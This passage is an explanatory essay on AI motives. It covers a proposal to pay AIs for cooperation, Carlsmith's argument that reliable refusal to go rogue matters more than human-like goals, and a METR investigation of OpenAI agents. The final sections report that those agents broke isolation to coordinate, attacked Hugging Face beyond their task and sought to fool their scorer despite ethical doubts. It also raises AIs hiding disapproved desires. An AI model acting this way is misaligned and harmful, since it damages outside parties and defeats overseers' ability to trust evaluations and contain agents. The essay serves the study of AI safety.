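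The calculation leaves out anything the AI wants that the developers can't easily provide. Redwood Research considers an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and harmful. If the developers satisfied the first group, the second could determine what the AI does, although the AI would still risk losing what it had been given if the developers caught it. An AI so powerful that it was nearly certain to succeed would also have little reason to settle for what the developers offered. An AI that already has what it wants may put less effort into its work, so the proposal includes an optional bonus for doing the task well.

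Finding out what the AI wants may be the hardest part. In two attempts to use the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed the task. In the other, it rejected both options. An AI may also hide a desire that it expects people to disapprove of. And some desires don't suit repeated trials. If an AI wants its developers to store it permanently, they can't honestly offer this in one trial and withhold it in the next.

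The robot that wants undamaged furniture for years to come is a poor candidate for such a deal, because the residents can't give it what it wants without largely giving up the use of their own chairs. The robot that only wants to avoid a penalty may be easier to live with, even though its makers never intended it to have that desire.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

Carlsmith asks whether an AI with strange, inhuman motives could still be safe. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present methods will produce such motives, and that these motives will lead to catastrophe in very powerful systems. Carlsmith agrees that the motives may well be strange. He also accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power would leave little that people value.

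But Carlsmith thinks developers need only an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue, not one they could trust to run the world. This refusal is a motive about actions, and it can work without a human-like picture of how the future should turn out. He compares it to image recognition, where a program can classify photographs of cats well enough for practical use even though it makes some mistakes no person would make.

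Suppose a robot has an odd idea of furniture that includes bicycles and leaves out stools, but it won't restrict the residents no matter what it might gain by doing so. The residents would be safer with this robot than with one that understands furniture exactly as its owner does but will do anything to preserve it.

That robot's refusal has to be reliable in new situations, though. If it has an equally odd idea of "restrict", it might leave the front door open but disable the lift, trapping a resident who uses a wheelchair. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make this kind of failure harder to predict, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people. His argument supports aiming for reliable refusal, but developers would still need evidence of what the AI counts as going rogue.

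### Inferring a motive after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security problems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although their instructions covered only the test problems. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why.

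The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents were already confident, correctly, that their problems were impossible to solve as instructed. They had also worked out how to produce the code that was supposed to prove success, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up this check. Somebody who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but didn't know about their false belief, would have expected them to submit the code and stop.

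The evidence came from the agents' messages and from records of their actions and written reasoning. The investigators had AI analysts label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
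| Shared resources or login details more generally | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol labelled interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions or records of other attempts as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and thinks these two motives are often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. Interest in the scorer could still be widespread even if many labels were wrong, but the 60–30 split is much less certain.

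It is also unclear what the agents ultimately wanted. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but give the others useful information. This counts against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, although some of them thought they could no longer pass. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may also have treated requests from one another as instructions.

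The 66 agents interested in wider access fit Bostrom's idea of means that suit many goals. He expects an agent to value survival only as far as it helps with something else, so the agents that gave up their own chances don't contradict his prediction about survival. The goal was easy for people to understand, which agrees with Carlsmith's earlier observation that misbehaving AIs mostly pursue recognisable goals such as finishing a task. The agents were still unsafe because, in Carlsmith's terms, they had too little inhibition. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these very rarely stopped them.

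OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't test how it behaved in different situations. One useful experiment would give it solvable problems, and another would convince it that the scorer checked only the final code. If it still attacked outside systems in both cases, the desire to fool the scorer would be a much weaker explanation. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would look for particular training runs that had reinforced it, and could take weeks or months.
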